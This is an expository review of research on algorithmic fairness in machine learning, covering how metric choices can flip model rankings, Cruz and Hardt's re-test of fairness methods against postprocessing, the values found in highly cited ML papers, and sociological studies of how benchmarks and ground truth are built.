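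An invented example shows how a choice about age alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models select customers as follows.

| | Under 25 | 25 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Selected by Model A | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Selected by Model B | 10 | 80 | 50 |

One team compares people aged 25 to 59 with everyone else. Model A selects 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, while Model B selects 10% and 30%, so Model A looks fairer. Another team compares people under 25 with everyone else and finds a gap of 20 percentage points for Model A and about four for Model B, so Model B looks fairer. Both teams could truthfully report that they tested for age discrimination on the same data.

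The figure of 0.04 probably makes fairness rankings look less stable than they are. Some of the seven versions use age as the protected attribute and others use marital status, and a model that is fair to young people may not be fair to divorced people. The fairness measure also uses only customers who opened a deposit, so chance affects it more. Rankings by equal selection rates, which use every customer, were more stable. Even so, a reader who learns only that a method did well on the bank data cannot know which of the seven versions it did well on.

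The audit ends in 2021 and leaves out work on images and text. In a smaller check of papers from two 2023 conferences, Simson and colleagues found that Adult was still the most popular dataset and that religion was still missing. The main change was the rapid adoption of Folktables, a newer collection of data from a US census survey.

### Testing fairness methods again

A typical computational paper on fairness proposes a method and reports that it beats earlier ones. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested such methods against postprocessing, one of the simplest. In postprocessing, the developer leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold so that error rates match across groups. A lender might approve Group A above a score of 600 and Group B above 570. Hardt and two colleagues proposed a version of this in their 2016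 paper on equality of opportunity, and hundreds of later papers reported improvements on it.

Cruz and Hardt thought many of these comparisons were unfair to postprocessing for two reasons. One was that researchers usually required postprocessing to make error rates exactly equal, while allowing their own method a small gap. Suppose a new method is 82% accurate with a gap of five percentage points, and postprocessing is 80% accurate with no gap. The new method looks more accurate, but postprocessing might also reach 82% if it were allowed the same gap.

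The other fault was that the new method might start from a better model. To check for this, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained for fairness and reset its thresholds to the values that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They called this "unprocessing". It shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so researchers can separate a gain in prediction from a gain in fairness.

The researchers ran their main tests on five Folktables tasks, such as predicting income or health insurance, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people. They trained 1,000 models per task, trying 50 settings for each of 20 combinations of ordinary algorithms and fairness methods. They picked the model with the most accurate underlying scores and postprocessed it, allowing gaps of different sizes. At every size of gap, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Further tests,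 including one on medical survey data, brought the total to 11,000 models and gave the same result.

Years of papers may therefore have reported progress that came from unequal comparisons. The re-test cannot show how many did, because it covered only five fairness methods and few of the others have ready-to-use code. The methods it covered sometimes improved predictions. In three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying scores, and separate thresholds could then deal with the gap between groups.

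Lenders may also be unable to use the best-performing method, because it requires them to know each applicant's race and apply different thresholds by race, which the law often forbids. Some of the more complicated methods need race data only during training, so they could still be useful.

Hardt was defending a method he had helped to invent, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results, so others can check them. Theory also supports the result, since the 2016 paper had already proved that postprocessing is nearly optimal when the underlying scores are nearly optimal predictions. Ordinary algorithms predict well from tables of data, so later researchers had reason to expect that postprocessing would be hard to beat on such data, but images and text remain untested.

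Similar re-tests of recommender systems and image generators found less progress than the literature had suggested, so weak comparisons are not unique to fairness research. Cruz and Hardt do not claim that anyone should equalise error rates. A developer who follows their advice will save a lot of computing time, but still has to answer critics who think error rates are the wrong thing to fix.

### What influential machine-learning papers value

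Fairness researchers learn what a good paper looks like from the wider discipline. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane also led the study of how FAccT and AIES papers deal with affected people, but the 2022 paper on values covers machine learning in general.

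Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They labelled each quality a sentence presented as desirable. For example, a claim that a method "outperforms" its rivals counted as valuing performance. They started with ethical principles from earlier lists, so that they would notice any that appeared, and added other values as they found them.

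| Value | Papers that express it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any social need that the research might serve, and only four argued rigorously that it served one. Only two mentioned that the work could do harm, although others dealt with subjects such as face-swapping and identifying people in images.

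The papers measured performance as an average over all cases, a habit that fairness metrics were designed to correct. But a fairness paper that beats earlier methods on a public dataset still satisfies all six values in the table, although it measures the first, performance, differently. An interview study with people a bank had turned down would satisfy few of them. This may help explain why computer scientists first accepted fairness in the form of metrics.

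The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more on whether it discussed social needs (0.60) or harms (0.79). Birhane and colleagues argue that the dominant values favour those who already have power. They report that many papers presented efficiency as a way to scale up, while none showed that it could help communities with few resources, and that the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% in ten years. These facts fit their argument, but counting values in papers cannot show who benefited from the research.

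The sample predates 2020, when NeurIPS first asked authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and its highly cited papers may differ from ordinary ones. Applying the same scheme to fairness papers would show how far they share the discipline's values, but nobody seems to have done this.

### How a team builds a benchmark

Papers record which data a team used but rarely how the team chose it. The sociologist Isak Engdahl observed such decisions in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. His fieldwork for *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) included a month in an American university laboratory. He also spent 14 months following online as a large technology company and several universities built a benchmark, a shared dataset and set of tests that researchers use to compare models. For this online work, he drew on 15 interviews, recorded workshops, the project's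 forum and its written instructions.

Almost a thousand people in several countries filmed the benchmark's videos of daily life with cameras on their heads. To decide what daily life includes, the team used a list of activities from an American government survey. The survey had its own categories, which count making breakfast, for example, as housework rather than childcare.

The list did not fit everyone, so researchers negotiated with the volunteers. One senior researcher asked them about their routines and hobbies. When someone mentioned rock climbing, which was not on the list, she asked the volunteer to film it. She also avoided collecting too many hours of the same activity, such as cycling, because the extra footage would add little to training a model.

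At one site, researchers drove to volunteers' homes, helped them put on the camera and waited outside in the car. The project used several kinds of camera because a model trained on footage from only one kind may fail on footage from another.

Two companies in the Global South then supplied workers to describe the footage. Two workers described each five-minute clip in short sentences about visible actions, such as folding a pizza box. The workers wrote about four million sentences, which the team estimated took almost 30 years of work. They were told to write this way because one of the planned tests was action recognition, and nobody recorded what the people in the footage were trying to do or how they felt.

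Finally, the team published the data and held a contest with a cash prize. Outside researchers reported errors, which the team corrected, and the best entries became part of the standard for the next contest.

Ethics did play a part in this process. University boards reviewed the project, volunteers learned to keep tattoos and other identifying marks out of view, and the team took care to protect undressed children in the footage. Filming in many countries also made the data less narrowly American. But Engdahl noticed that the team explained its choices more readily when the law was involved than when it borrowed activities from a survey.

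Because of the borrowed list, a home assistant trained on these videos might work worse for families whose chores are rare in the United States. An auditor who compared the model's errors by country would miss the problem in activities that nobody had filmed. By then, the choice of activities would look fixed, since outsiders find it harder to see how a benchmark was made once many people use it.

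### Where a team could stop and think

Florian Jaton, another sociologist, studies how computer scientists make "ground truth", the set of answers they treat as correct. He spent 30 months with AI teams as both a scholar and a technician, according to *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* in Issues in Science and Technology. His mainly theoretical paper *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021) divides the making of ground truth into defining a problem, assembling data and labelling the data.

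Researchers have to define the problem they want a program to solve. Jaton followed an image-processing group that wanted to write a program for saliency detection, or finding the parts of a picture that stand out. The group began by criticising earlier research, reading philosophy and cognitive science, and imagining industrial uses. Other teams instead start by finding out what labels they can get, then define a problem they can use those labels to solve.

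Labelling also involves judgement. For a public dataset of 32,203 photographs, one person drew a box around each face and two others checked it. Anyone who later tests a face detector on the dataset treats these boxes as the right answers. If all three people overlooked a face in shadow, a detector that found it would score lower. If they overlooked dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones, a comparison of error rates could miss the problem or even penalise the better detector.

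Computer scientists may still be unmoved by complaints about bias because, Jaton suggests, the word has a technical meaning in their field. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" for the assumptions that allow a program to go beyond the examples it has seen. Without them, a program could only look up old cases, so a researcher trained to use the word this way may think that a demand to remove all bias makes no sense.

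Drawing on the philosopher William James, Jaton suggests judging projects by whether teams stop to explore choices that could have gone another way. One such choice, in a credit-scoring project that an Italian professor described to Fahimi and colleagues, was the period used to define default. The bank's budget determined that period before anyone could explore alternatives.

Jaton proposes that teams document these hesitations so that others can count them at each of the three stages and plot them on a graph. He calls the idea speculative and admits that it may seem bureaucratic. It would also favour teams that write a lot, and a team could record twenty doubts and still choose badly. But the records would be useful. They could explain, for example, why a team had deleted Native American defendants from its data, which most COMPAS papers don't do.

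### Which interview claims the evidence supports

The dataset audit strongly supports a claim from the interviews that researchers prefer forms of fairness that are easy to store, share and compare. Two datasets dominate the experiments, and most researchers who use COMPAS reduce race to two groups.

The re-test partly supports the interviewees who complained of repetitive papers, because it suggests that much of the work on new methods added little, at least for tabular data. It cannot show that pressure to publish was the cause, since haste, copying an accepted way of comparing methods, or an honest mistake could each have led to the same paper.

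Engdahl also found that articulation work, the planning and coordination that makes research possible, organises daily life in a computer-vision laboratory. This makes the interviewees' accounts of such work more believable and suggests that much of the burden comes with AI research whether or not it is about fairness.

Other claims cannot be checked against published papers. If a paper has no user study, readers can't tell whether the team ran out of time or never planned one. They also can't see that a laboratory chose a topic to keep its staff employed, or that a bank refused to pay for a second model. The interviews and the NoBIAS ethnography are still the main evidence for these claims.

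Nobody seems to have published a long ethnography of a laboratory running fairness experiments. An ethnographer who sat with a doctoral student preparing the COMPAS data could learn why the student drops four racial categories. The student might have copied another team's code, chosen a method that works only for two groups, or followed a supervisor's advice. The remedy depends on the reason, since better shared code would help only in the first case.

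The ethnographer could also follow a project from its grant proposal to its last paper and note what the team dropped, including any user study. She or he could then spend similar time in a neighbouring laboratory that does not work on fairness, to see whether fairness projects need more coordination than others.

Access would be difficult because a bank might not allow an outsider into its meetings. People who know someone is watching may also explain their choices more carefully than usual. Saved versions of the laboratory's code would help with this second problem by showing when somebody deleted a group from the data. The ethnographer could compare that date with the reasons people gave afterwards.
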